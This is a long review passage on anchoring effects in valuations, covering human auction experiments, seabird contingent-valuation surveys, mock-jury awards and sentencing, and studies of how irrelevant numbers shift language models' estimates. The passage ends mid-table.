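In *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, Brzozowicz (2020) used anchors that carried some information. Young women in Poland valued a mascara that the country's cosmetics shops didn't sell. In two experiments, the anchor was another participant's guess at its market price, either 20 or 70 zlotys. In the other two, one group saw the real price of a similar mascara, 68.42 zlotys, and the other group saw no anchor. Two of the four experiments used auctions in which the highest bidder bought the mascara at the second-highest bid, a rule that makes it best to bid one's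 true value. The other two asked for hypothetical prices.

| Anchors compared | Valuation | People | Average answers in zlotys | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of 20 or 70 | Real auction | 47 | 12.17 and 15.26 | +25% |
| Guess of 20 or 70 | Hypothetical | 51 | 23.00 and 21.92 | −5% |
| None or market price | Real auction | 138 | 27.28 and 30.66 | +12% |
| None or market price | Hypothetical | 150 | 33.99 and 38.81 | +14% |

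Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Brzozowicz concludes that only the market price affected valuations and suggests that real consequences weaken anchoring.

I̶t̶ is hard to draw either conclusion from these figures.

The largest proportional change came in the first auction, which had only 47 bidders, too few to reliably detect a real effect. The market price raised answers by 3.4 zlotys in the auction and 4.8 in the hypothetical version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brzozowicz also showed advertisements and passed the mascara around in the two later experiments, so the type of anchor was not the only change.

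### Pooled estimates and publication bias

To make sense of their own result, Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1,493 papers that cited the 2003 study for those that had tested anchoring with real consequences. They found 19, including their own. The table shows their figures for the experiments discussed so far. They call an anchor "questionable" if the experimenters meant it to be uninformative but participants might have thought it was informative.

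| Experiment | Average sample | Valuation | Anchor | High/low ratio | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Buying goods | Questionable | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Bergman and colleagues | 116 | Buying goods | Questionable | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 117 | Buying goods | Questionable | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Maniadis, Tufano and List | 116 | Payment for hearing sounds | Informative | 1.29 | 0.22 |
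| Tufano | 134 | Payment for a bad-tasting drink | Informative | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 79 | Selling goods | Uninformative | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Buying goods | Uninformative | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 108 | Selling lotteries | Uninformative | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Selling wine | Uninformative | 1.05 | 0.09 |

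The effect sizes appear to have no sign, so a ratio below 1 means that the high-anchor group gave slightly lower prices.

Across all 19 studies, informative and questionable anchors had a sizeable effect, and uninformative ones had none. But only two teams ran the studies with uninformative anchors, so anything else those teams had in common could also explain the difference.

In the full list, smaller experiments tend to have larger effects. This pattern often comes from publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results. Every effect size above 1 comes from experiments that averaged fewer than 100 people. Of the six entries with more than 180 people, five have effect sizes below 0.35. The entry with by far the largest sample is a set of field experiments on "pay what you want" prices by Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, which averaged 1,383 people and had an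 effect size of 0.14. Field experiments may also have weaker effects for other reasons, such as customers giving less attention to the anchor.

Yoon and colleagues checked for publication bias by examining the significant p-values in their own and earlier experiments. If researchers had tried many analyses and published only the significant ones, these values should cluster just below 0.05. But 24 of the 26 were below 0.025, which points to a real effect. The test is less decisive because each participant priced six items, so the results for those items are not independent.

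The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from judgements of every kind, including questions of fact. The average effect size is 0.83. The paper reports extensive publication bias, but the effect stays large after corrections for it. About 94 percent of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on valuations or in any particular experiment.

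Publication bias may be a more serious problem for incidental anchors, numbers that people happen to see without having to compare them with anything. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, examined these studies and found that 73 percent of the published tests were significant. Using a statistical model, it estimated that only 6 percent would be significant if researchers published every test, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. This is a reason to doubt that incidental anchors affect valuations, but it doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers first ask people whether they would accept the anchor as a price.

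### When is the effect larger?

The argument that people ignore numbers they know to be random rests mostly on comparisons across studies. Yoon and colleagues found evidence against it when they varied the source of the anchor within one experiment. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised valuations by about 21 cents for people who drew a card and 18 cents for those who used their social security number. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the instructions told participants to convert the number on their card into a price but didn't rule out a connection between that number and the item's true price. For factual questions, Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment by Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz that found weaker anchoring with explicitly random numbers. Yet Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel of fortune spin, and the number it landed on still affected their estimates.

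Yoon and colleagues measured how well the anchors matched plausible prices by the share of bids that fell between $25 and $75. The share was 8 percent for the chocolates in their first experiment and 67 percent for the keyboard. Anchoring was stronger for items with a larger share. This compared different items and studies, but Brzozowicz reports that Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo found within a single study that an anchor worked only when they presented it as a plausible price.

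The UCLA students gave low prices, so many of their anchors were implausible. Allowing for this reduced the gap between their results and those of Yoon and colleagues by roughly a third. Implausible anchors can't explain the Amsterdam result, because the die gave prices from €0 to €9.90, a plausible range when the average student wanted about €6.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which more extreme anchors produced larger effects. This is consistent with the point about plausibility, because lowering a low anchor and raising a high one puts more of the plausible range between them.

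Comparisons across studies, including those in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, suggest that incentives reduce anchoring. But studies with incentives tend to differ from those without them in other ways. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, included an experiment that found no detectable effect of incentives and was the same size as the preregistered one. That experiment is better evidence than the comparisons, although it concerns numerical judgements in general. Experiments by Yoon and colleagues also show that anchors still affect bids for goods when the bids have real consequences.

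Ioannidis and colleagues found somewhat stronger anchoring for unfamiliar goods when the anchor was informative or questionable, but the difference was only marginally significant and comes entirely from comparisons between studies. Their classification is also debatable. They count lotteries as unfamiliar, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the lack of anchoring in their lottery experiment to people being used to risky choices about money. Replications with unpleasant sounds and drinks should have shown the strongest effects if unfamiliarity strengthens anchoring, but their effects are among the weakest.

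People's experience may matter too. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked people how much they would want to be paid for a work task. The anchor had more effect on those with less education and less experience of the labour market. Education was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between people could explain the result.

Remembering a past price did not clearly protect people from anchoring in the third experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the most direct test of whether knowing a market price helps. They randomly chose which sessions would include a question about past purchases. However, students in the other sessions may have thought of past prices without being asked, and some of those who were asked may have remembered them badly. The die in the Amsterdam experiment had no effect to begin with, so the trading there shows only that people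 use market prices when they see them.

### How both sides can be right

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fudenberg and colleagues think anchoring of valuations is real but small, and Yoon and colleagues find it weaker than the 2003 study did. Neither side's data suggest that the threefold differences in that study are typical.

An anchor may also work differently in different experiments. A student who half suspects that the number on her form is related to the price has a reason to move her bid towards it, but she has no such reason if she has just rolled the number on a die. Ioannidis and colleagues go further and argue that anchored bids look arbitrary because people are too willing to treat a number as a clue, not because they lack preferences.

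That explanation fits most of the results, but it doesn't easily explain the card experiment. Drawing a card from a numbered deck is about as obviously random as pressing a key on a computer, and the two procedures were otherwise similar, yet one produced a clear effect and the other produced none. Participants may have understood the cards differently, but nobody asked them. To help settle this, an experiment could randomly give some people a die and others an unexplained number, then have both groups price the same item.

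Findings also differ on whether anchors affect buying or selling prices more. Fudenberg and colleagues report that Simonson and Drolet found an effect on buying prices but not on selling prices. Sugden and colleagues found a stronger effect on selling prices, and Ioannidis and colleagues found no difference across the studies they reviewed. This matters for harms because researchers can price them by asking what people would pay to avoid them or what payment people would accept to bear them.

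The biggest gap is that none of the 19 studies with real consequences tested a visibly random anchor on an unpleasant experience. The UCLA lotteries were the only unfamiliar things that people in those studies priced after seeing such an anchor. The evidence that people ignore random numbers therefore comes from wine, office supplies and simple gambles, for which most of them already had some idea of a reasonable price.

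## Do anchors move the value people put on hypothetical harms?

When governments and courts need to put a value on a harm such as an oil spill or a serious injury, they usually have to ask people who haven't suffered it. Researchers have tested how anchors affect these answers in surveys about public goods and in simulated court cases. In both, the answers had no real consequences.

### Paying to protect seabirds

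Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean air or the survival of a rare species. Respondents read about a problem and a programme to deal with it, then answer questions about what they would pay for the programme. For example, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) used a national survey to estimate what US households would pay to prevent another oil spill like the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska.

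Researchers can ask respondents an open question, about the most they would pay for a programme, or a referendum question, about whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a set price, such as $50. In the referendum format, researchers show different respondents different prices and estimate willingness to pay from the share who say yes at each one. Referendum questions tend to produce much higher estimates than open ones. Supporters of the referendum format argue that it gives people a better reason to answer truthfully. In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) argue instead that the difference comes from anchoring.

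On their account, the price in a yes-or-no question can make the respondent more willing to agree to it. If the survey then asks for the most she would pay, the price can also pull that answer toward it. The two questions have the same form as a standard anchoring experiment, in which a comparison is followed by an open answer.

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes how Green and colleagues tested the effect of anchors on visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor answered five questions. One asked what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from dying in oil spills, and another what they would pay to reduce car accidents in California by 20 percent. The other three were factual, such as the height of the tallest redwood in California. One group answered without anchors, and the researchers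 used the 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles of its answers as anchors for five other groups.

Visitors who first considered paying $5 for the seabirds offered $20.30 on average, while those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. This gives an anchoring index of 0.31 and a logarithmic index of 0.45. For the redwood, anchors of 180 and 1,200 feet led to average estimates of 282 and 844 feet, which gives an anchoring index of 0.55 and a logarithmic index of 0.58. The valuation was somewhat less sensitive to its anchor than the factual estimate was, but the average offer still rose sevenfold because the seabird anchors were so far apart. These figures are means, which a few very generous offers can raise a lot.

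The anchors also affected the yes-or-no answers. Across the five questions, only 4.3 percent of unanchored answers were above the highest anchor, but 21.6 percent of people asked about that anchor said it was too low. The lowest anchor had a smaller effect. Of the unanchored answers, 21.5 percent were below it, and 15.8 percent of people asked about it said it was too high. Kahneman and colleagues attribute a similar imbalance in an earlier study to most such quantities having no upper limit but being unable to fall below zero. Because of the anchors' effects, the average willingness to pay that the researchers inferred from yes-or-no answers was about four times the unanchored average, or 2.2 times with a method that makes fewer statistical assumptions.

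The yes-or-no format also inflated answers to the factual questions, by a factor of 3.0 on the first method and 2.1 on the second. Nobody has a tactical reason to exaggerate the height of a tree, so incentives can't explain that inflation. The pattern for seabirds was very similar, so incentives probably don't explain it either.

However, a price in a survey isn't clearly an arbitrary anchor. A respondent who is asked about $400 could reasonably suppose that the programme costs about that much per household, or that other people would consider paying it. She can't know that the researchers took the figure from a list of percentiles. The experiment shows that the first price strongly influences respondents' answers, but not how much of that influence would remain if they knew the price was arbitrary.

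The choice of prices can also distort a survey's results without changing anyone's answer. Parsons and Myers (2016) found that the highest price in the survey nearly determined the estimated value of protecting an endangered shorebird. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that chance in how prices are assigned to questionnaires can matter too. These problems arise when researchers turn yeses and noes into an average, so they aren't examples of anchoring. But anchoring could make the first one worse. If people agree too readily to high prices, researchers may never reach a price that nearly everyone refuses, and will have to guess how much more the people still saying yes would pay.

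### Sums requested for an injury

Jurors in civil cases have to value injuries that most of them have never had. *From Meaning to Money*, a paper on jury awards, explains that this is hard because pain and bereavement are intangible, the lifelong effects of an injury are uncertain, and jurors get little guidance. But they often hear a number, because the injured person's lawyer may ask for a specific sum.

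In 1996, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein had students act as jurors in simulated injury cases. The students awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more, even when the request was extremely high. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), puts the effect in this experiment at between 1.2 and 2.5 standard deviations. But it lists only 11 to 14 people for each comparison, so those figures are very imprecise.

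A juror who moves towards the sum a lawyer requests isn't necessarily making a mistake, because that sum, unlike a spin of the wheel, can be informative. The lawyer knows the medical evidence and probably knows what other juries have awarded, though she also has a reason to exaggerate.

In the 1996 study, larger requests raised the awards without changing how severe the students thought the harm was, so the requests had not simply convinced them that the injury was worse. But the students may have taken the request as a hint about what courts normally award. The wine experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* has much the same problem.

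*All anchors are not created equal* comes closer to separating the number from the information. The researchers gave 180 jury-eligible adults a personal injury case in which the defendant was already liable. Some read a request for $175,000 for pain and suffering. Others read a request for $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month over two years, which each come to about $175,000. A control group saw no request.

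Jurors gave larger awards after the $175,000 and $10-an-hour requests than after the monthly request or no request. The four requests should have had the same effect if jurors had used only the total. The form of the request did not affect how jurors rated the parties or their attorneys.

This result also doesn't fit easily with the idea that answers simply move towards whatever number people see, since the smallest number led to some of the largest awards. Perhaps people decided that $10 an hour sounded reasonable and then multiplied it by the number of hours. Awards in that group also varied more than those in the monthly and control groups, as we might expect if only some people did the multiplication.

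Units also affect judges' sentencing. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges who set sentences in months imposed shorter ones than judges who set them in years.

The evidence is mixed on whether an absurdly high request backfires by damaging the plaintiff's credibility, as some researchers have suggested. Several studies, including Chapman and Bornstein's, found that awards kept rising even when requests became outlandish. When Bystranowski and colleagues compared effects across studies, moderate anchors had the largest effects and the highest anchors the smallest, but the differences were not statistically significant.

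### Sentences after a roll of the dice

A prison sentence is a judgement about what punishment someone deserves rather than a direct valuation of harm, but like a damages award, it requires someone to turn the seriousness of a case into a number. The best-known test of arbitrary anchors on legal experts used sentencing decisions.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave legal professionals a criminal case and a demand for a particular sentence. In the first experiment, the demand came from someone whose opinion should have been irrelevant. In the second, the participants learned that the demand was random. In the third, they threw dice to set it themselves. In all three experiments, participants gave longer sentences when the demand was higher.

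The effects were large, at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations respectively, and were about the same size whether or not people knew that the number was random. But the experiments had only 42, 39 and 52 participants, and the margin of error for each effect runs from barely above zero to well over 1. These estimates are too imprecise to show that knowing the number was random made no difference.

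*Anchoring effect*, the textbook chapter, describes a related experiment in which judges learned that a computer science student thought the sentence should be either 12 or 34 months. The judges' sentences differed by almost 8 months, an anchoring index of about 0.36. The student had no legal expertise, but the judges could still have taken his view, unlike a dice roll, as a sign of what ordinary people would consider fair.

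The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues covers 8,549 people, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Some studies compared an anchor with no anchor and others compared a high anchor with a low one, so the researchers analysed the two designs separately. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

| Studies included | Anchor against none | High against low |
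|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Legally irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Figures from one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Answers with no upper limit | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Answers within a fixed range | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Publication bias appears to have inflated the averages by roughly half, but a moderate effect remains after correcting for this bias. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both designs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

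Figures from the parties, such as a plaintiff's request, had larger effects than irrelevant anchors, as we would expect if people use those figures partly as information, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret because "irrelevant" here is mostly a legal category. It includes numbers with no connection to the case, such as the cost of renovating a courtroom, but also awards in unrelated cases and evidence that judges are legally required to ignore, which can still be informative. The average effect of irrelevant anchors is therefore not an estimate of how strongly an arbitrary number affects a sentence or an award.

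The dice experiment is therefore the clearest evidence on arbitrary anchors, but it conflicts with the Amsterdam wine experiment, where a die roll had no effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reports that later studies of priced goods have generally found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones. The dice result may have been due to chance in a small sample.

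Both results may be right. Students have some idea of what wine costs, but lawyers can't determine the length of a sentence from a case description. Lawyers may also start from the prosecutor's demand out of habit, even when they know it is meaningless. If the difference comes from the lack of a familiar price, arbitrary numbers should strongly affect valuations of unfamiliar harms. If it comes from habit, the lawyers' result may not extend beyond courtrooms. I put more weight on the larger Amsterdam study as a test of random numbers in general, but it provides little evidence about harms.

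### Agreement on outrage but not on dollars

*Punitive Damages*, a book on how juries decide, compares two verdicts against BMW in Alabama. The cases were identical and had the same judge, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim.

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein investigated where such differences come from. They wrote 28 short descriptions of cases in which a company's product had injured someone, and had 899 jury-eligible adults judge ten each. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on seven-point scales. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

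On average, the three groups ranked the cases in much the same order. The ranking by dollars correlated 0.92 with the ranking by punishment and 0.80 with the ranking by outrage. But these rankings combined the answers of about 107 people per case, and individuals agreed much less, especially about money.

We can measure this by the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people or random noise. The table gives that share, along with results from an earlier study in which 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium valued solutions to 37 public problems. The last column uses only each person's ranking of the items.

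| Answer | Share due to the item | Share after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company | 29% | 42% |
| Severity of punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 6% | 51% |
| Importance of the public problem | 16% | 28% |
| Political support for a solution | 8% | 26% |
| Willingness to pay for a solution | 4% | 23% |

The raw dollar awards are almost entirely noise, but converting them to ranks makes them about as informative as the ratings. Taking logarithms works nearly as well, raising the share that isn't noise from 6 to 42 percent. People must therefore agree fairly well about which cases deserve larger awards, and disagree mainly about how large awards should be in general.

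People agree only partly even in their punishment ratings, where differences between cases account for only about half the variance. Agreement about outrage also doesn't show agreement about harm. In a related experiment, people's outrage did not depend on whether the injury was mild or severe, although their punishment ratings and awards did.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from research on perception. Psychologists who ask people to assign numbers to the loudness of tones often start by giving one tone a number, such as 10, known as the modulus. Without a modulus, people agree fairly well about the ratios between tones, but some use large numbers throughout and others use small ones. We don't usually conclude that a person who says 200 hears a tone as louder than a person who says 20 does.

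A dollar award also starts at zero, has no upper limit, and comes without a modulus. Suppose two jurors agree that one company behaved twice as badly as another. One juror might award $50,000 and $100,000, while the other awards $1 million and $2 million. Both pairs fit their shared judgement, so they can't use it to decide which pair is right. An outside number, such as a lawyer's request or the price in a survey, can give them a starting point. This resembles coherent arbitrariness, except that here people may choose their own arbitrary starting point when nobody gives them one.

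The differences between people's answers could still reflect differences in their values. A juror who sets high awards might want harsher punishment, and a generous survey respondent might care more about seabirds. If so, the size of their answers should correlate with other things about them. Kahneman and colleagues report that willingness to pay for public goods usually has little or no correlation with income or involvement in environmental issues. In the study of punitive damages, neither demographic characteristics nor people's views about what mattered in the cases predicted who would set high awards. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much of the variation is arbitrary.

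Awards were still inconsistent when the researchers simulated juries of 12 by combining individual answers. The average correlation between the awards of different juries was only 0.42. In the experiments in *Punitive Damages*, more than 600 mock juries actually deliberated, and discussion did not moderate their verdicts.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, contrast the erratic dollar scale with a bounded scale from 0 to 6. In the legal meta-analysis, limiting the possible answers did not reliably reduce anchoring. Answers within a fixed range showed a larger anchoring effect than unlimited ones in one design and a smaller effect in the other, and neither difference was significant. But the fixed ranges in those studies were things like the legal minimum and maximum for a prison term. A judge who can choose anything from one to ten years still has to decide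 how many months go with a given degree of seriousness, so the range doesn't provide a modulus. The meta-analysis shows that a cap on awards is not enough to prevent anchoring, but it leaves open whether anchors would affect a seven-point rating as much.

If anchors only supply a missing modulus, the reference number that sets a scale, they should change the level of people's valuations but not their order, as long as the same anchor applies to everything a person values. In real cases, though, each harm tends to come with its own number. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, for an injury to a child caused by a faulty safety cap, or for both. Participants learned that the victims had already received $10 million in compensation for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury.

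People who saw only one case set a median punitive award of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among people who saw both, the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury, and 75 percent set the larger award for the injury. The compensation figures probably acted as anchors when people judged a case alone, although Kahneman and colleagues think that seeing the cases side by side also changed how outrageous the fraud seemed. The experiment did not vary the compensation, so it can't separate these explanations. If the anchors were responsible, they not only inflated the awards but also led people to punish a financial loss more than an injury to a child.

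## Do irrelevant numbers move language models' estimates?

Most tests of anchoring in language models ask about facts, such as the number of trees in the Amazon rainforest. A language model writes its answer one token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because each conversation can start afresh. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, with a low anchor, a high anchor or none. With human subjects they usually have to compare different people, because someone who has seen a low anchor can't forget it before seeing a high one.

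### Avocados and socks

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions. Human annotators wrote a few sample questions, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to produce more like them, and kept those with checkable answers that common models were unlikely to have memorised. For example, few texts mention that the Eiffel Tower shrinks by about 15 centimetres in winter, though its height is well known.

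Sixty of the questions use the standard two-step procedure, in which the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor and then gives its own estimate. One such quantity is the water that the world's avocado growers use in a year, for which the anchor is either 3.65 or 10.85 billion cubic metres and the true value is 6.9 billion. The other forty questions skip the comparison and start with an irrelevant statement. For instance, the model reads that there are 939 socks in your drawer before it estimates the number of trees in the Amazon in billions.

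The number of socks is an arbitrary anchor, but the avocado figures may not be. All the two-step anchors lie between half and twice the true value, so staying near them is a reasonable strategy for a model with little idea of the answer. The number of socks also resembles the incidental numbers in human experiments, for which the evidence of any effect is weak.

Some of the sixty two-step questions ask for legal judgements or willingness to pay, such as the price of a cinema ticket, rather than facts. The annotators took the "true value" for these from surveys or market research where they could. The overall results combine these questions with the factual ones.

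For the two-step questions, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after each anchor, dropped the highest and lowest 15 percent, and calculated the anchoring index from the medians of the rest. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the range they give for people. For the questions with irrelevant numbers, they paired 100 answers given with the anchor with 100 given without it, and averaged the percentage change across pairs. They counted these questions as anchored if the difference was significant and the average change exceeded 20 percent.

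The table shows results for eight of the eleven models. A number followed by "B" at the end of a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Questions anchored, two-step | Average change, irrelevant number | Questions anchored, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 62% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 23% | 34% |
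| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 23% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33% | 8% | 5% |

Irrelevant numbers shifted every model's estimates on some questions, but generally had less effect on larger models. The effect was large for the smallest models, while for Qwen3-235B it met the threshold on only two of the forty questions.

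However, both measures can overstate anchoring. On a few questions, some models' estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchors, so Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index. Suppose a model's median estimate for the avocados is 9 billion after the low anchor and 5 billion after the high one. Its index is −0.56, but SynAnchors records 0.56 and counts the question as anchored. This means the averages can't be compared directly with the range of 0.4 to 0.6 for people.

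The measure for irrelevant numbers also ignores direction, and it includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model answers 10, 12 and 8 without the anchor and 12, 8 and 10 with it, the set of answers is the same, but the average change within pairs is 26 percent. The significance test would keep this question out of the count of anchored questions, but the average change is not corrected for ordinary variation.

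The table doesn't establish whether models ignore irrelevant numbers more readily than relevant ones, because the two sets differ in their questions, procedures and thresholds. A better test would present the same number in two ways. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this by attributing the number either to a random generator or to a reliable source. According to the same paper, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways of placing them in a prompt.

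### Does reasoning help?

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They had the lowest overall rates of anchoring in SynAnchors, at 25 and 22 percent of questions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, had a rate of 27 percent, only about two percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and the models differ in many other ways. Because of budget limits, Qwen3-235B gave only 30 answers per two-step question, which makes a significant difference harder to find.

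Huang and colleagues used another language model to detect mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They found that mentions were more common on questions where DeepSeek-R1 had anchored, and they take this as a sign that other information dilutes the anchor's influence as the model reasons. But the model may have mentioned the anchor more often on questions where it had little other information to use, and we would expect it to anchor on those questions anyway.

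A more direct test added reasoning to models that didn't already use it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had to work out their own criteria for an answer, in up to 128 tokens, before giving a final estimate. The share of two-step questions on which the models anchored fell from 38 to 19 percent for Llama and from 43 to 34 percent for Qwen. On questions with irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29 to 33 percent for Llama and from 35 to 50 percent for Qwen. Extra reasoning may have made the answers more variable, which can show up as anchoring on this measure, but the result doesn't support the idea that reasoning removes the effect of an irrelevant number.

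Other studies have had mixed results on whether better models anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites one that found less anchoring among reasoning models in simulated price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models continued to anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later, and all of them anchored in the same direction as people.

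### A slot machine and nine possible answers

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) wanted to predict which estimates an irrelevant number would move. They took 50 factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, from a public collection of anchoring experiments on people. They gave the model the Gandhi question either alone or after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64, or on 79.

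The researchers read off the probabilities the model assigned to nine listed answers instead of letting it write its own. For Gandhi, the answers were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. A longer number can consist of more tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would put it at a disadvantage, so they averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities for each answer. They then rescaled the results so that the nine probabilities added up to 1.

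They measured the anchor's effect with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

distance = ½ × Σ |probability without anchor − probability with anchor|.

Here is an invented example with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Without anchor | After high anchor | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 74 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
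| 78 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The changes add up to 0.30. The distance is half that, 0.15, because the sum counts the moved probability twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase. The anchor moved 15 percentage points of probability from the two lower answers to the highest. The average estimate, weighted by probability, rises from 73.6 to 74.6.

The distance can detect changes that wouldn't show up in a single answer, as in this example, where 74 remains the most likely answer throughout. But like the measures in SynAnchors, it doesn't show which way the estimate moved. If the anchor had instead changed the three probabilities to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the distance would still have been 0.15, although the average estimate would have fallen to 72.6. Owusu and Feldman therefore checked direction separately and found that 82.5 percent of the shifts in the average estimate were towards the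 anchor.

### Certainty matters more than accuracy

Owusu and Feldman measured a model's certainty as the probability of its most likely answer before any anchor was shown, which is 0.50 in the example. They measured accuracy by how far the model's unanchored probabilities were, on average, from the true value.

The study covered six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. The three in each family were a base model, trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests; and a distilled model, trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1.

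Across all six models, anchors had less effect when the model was more certain. Each standard deviation increase in certainty was associated with a decrease in distance of about 0.04, or 0.05 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Accuracy had no detectable effect after adjusting for certainty, and a model that strongly favoured a wrong answer was about as hard to move as one that strongly favoured the right one. The main results held when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions.

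Part of this relationship may follow from the arithmetic of probabilities. Suppose an anchor triples the odds that a model picks the higher of two answers. If the model was evenly divided, the probability of the higher answer rises from 50 to 75 percent, a distance of 0.25. If the model gave that answer only a 5 percent chance, the probability rises to about 14 percent, a distance of 0.09, even though the anchor has the same effect on the odds. Certainty can still serve as a warning sign, but the result doesn't show that the anchor has less influence when a model is certain.

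The relationship between certainty and distance was stronger in models that had further training. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a reduction in distance of about 0.08 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.07 in the distilled ones. In the base models the reduction was only about 0.01, which could be due to chance. Owusu and Feldman suggest that certainty matters within each base model too, and that combining the two models hides this because their probabilities aren't on comparable scales.

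They base this suggestion on a separate regression for each model. These regressions are hard to interpret and are weaker evidence than the combined analyses. Each regression includes a term for every question, and a model has only one certainty score per question, so the question terms should already absorb anything that certainty could explain.

### High anchors and low anchors

High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, even after allowing for certainty and accuracy. When Owusu and Feldman analysed the six models separately, the difference was significant in four. The survey of museum visitors showed a similar imbalance. One possible explanation is that most quantities have no upper limit, but that is less convincing here because the model could only choose among nine listed answers.

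The low anchors also had less consistent effects in the instruction-tuned models. In the base models, at least 92 percent of shifts went towards the anchor, whether it was high or low. After instruction tuning, the average estimate moved towards the low anchor on 64 percent of questions in Llama and only 50 percent in Qwen, the rate expected by chance. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that the distances in those cases may reflect general instability rather than anchoring. Simply adding a sentence about a slot machine might change a model's probabilities, and their unanchored prompts had no such sentence.

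Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, dealt with this problem by using control prompts that kept the sentence but replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's with the same number of tokens. They turned 100 questions from the same collection into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered answers, and averaged the results over 20 random orders of the answers. The table shows the total variation distance and how far each anchor moved the average estimate, as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest answer.

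| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Distance, low anchor | Distance, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
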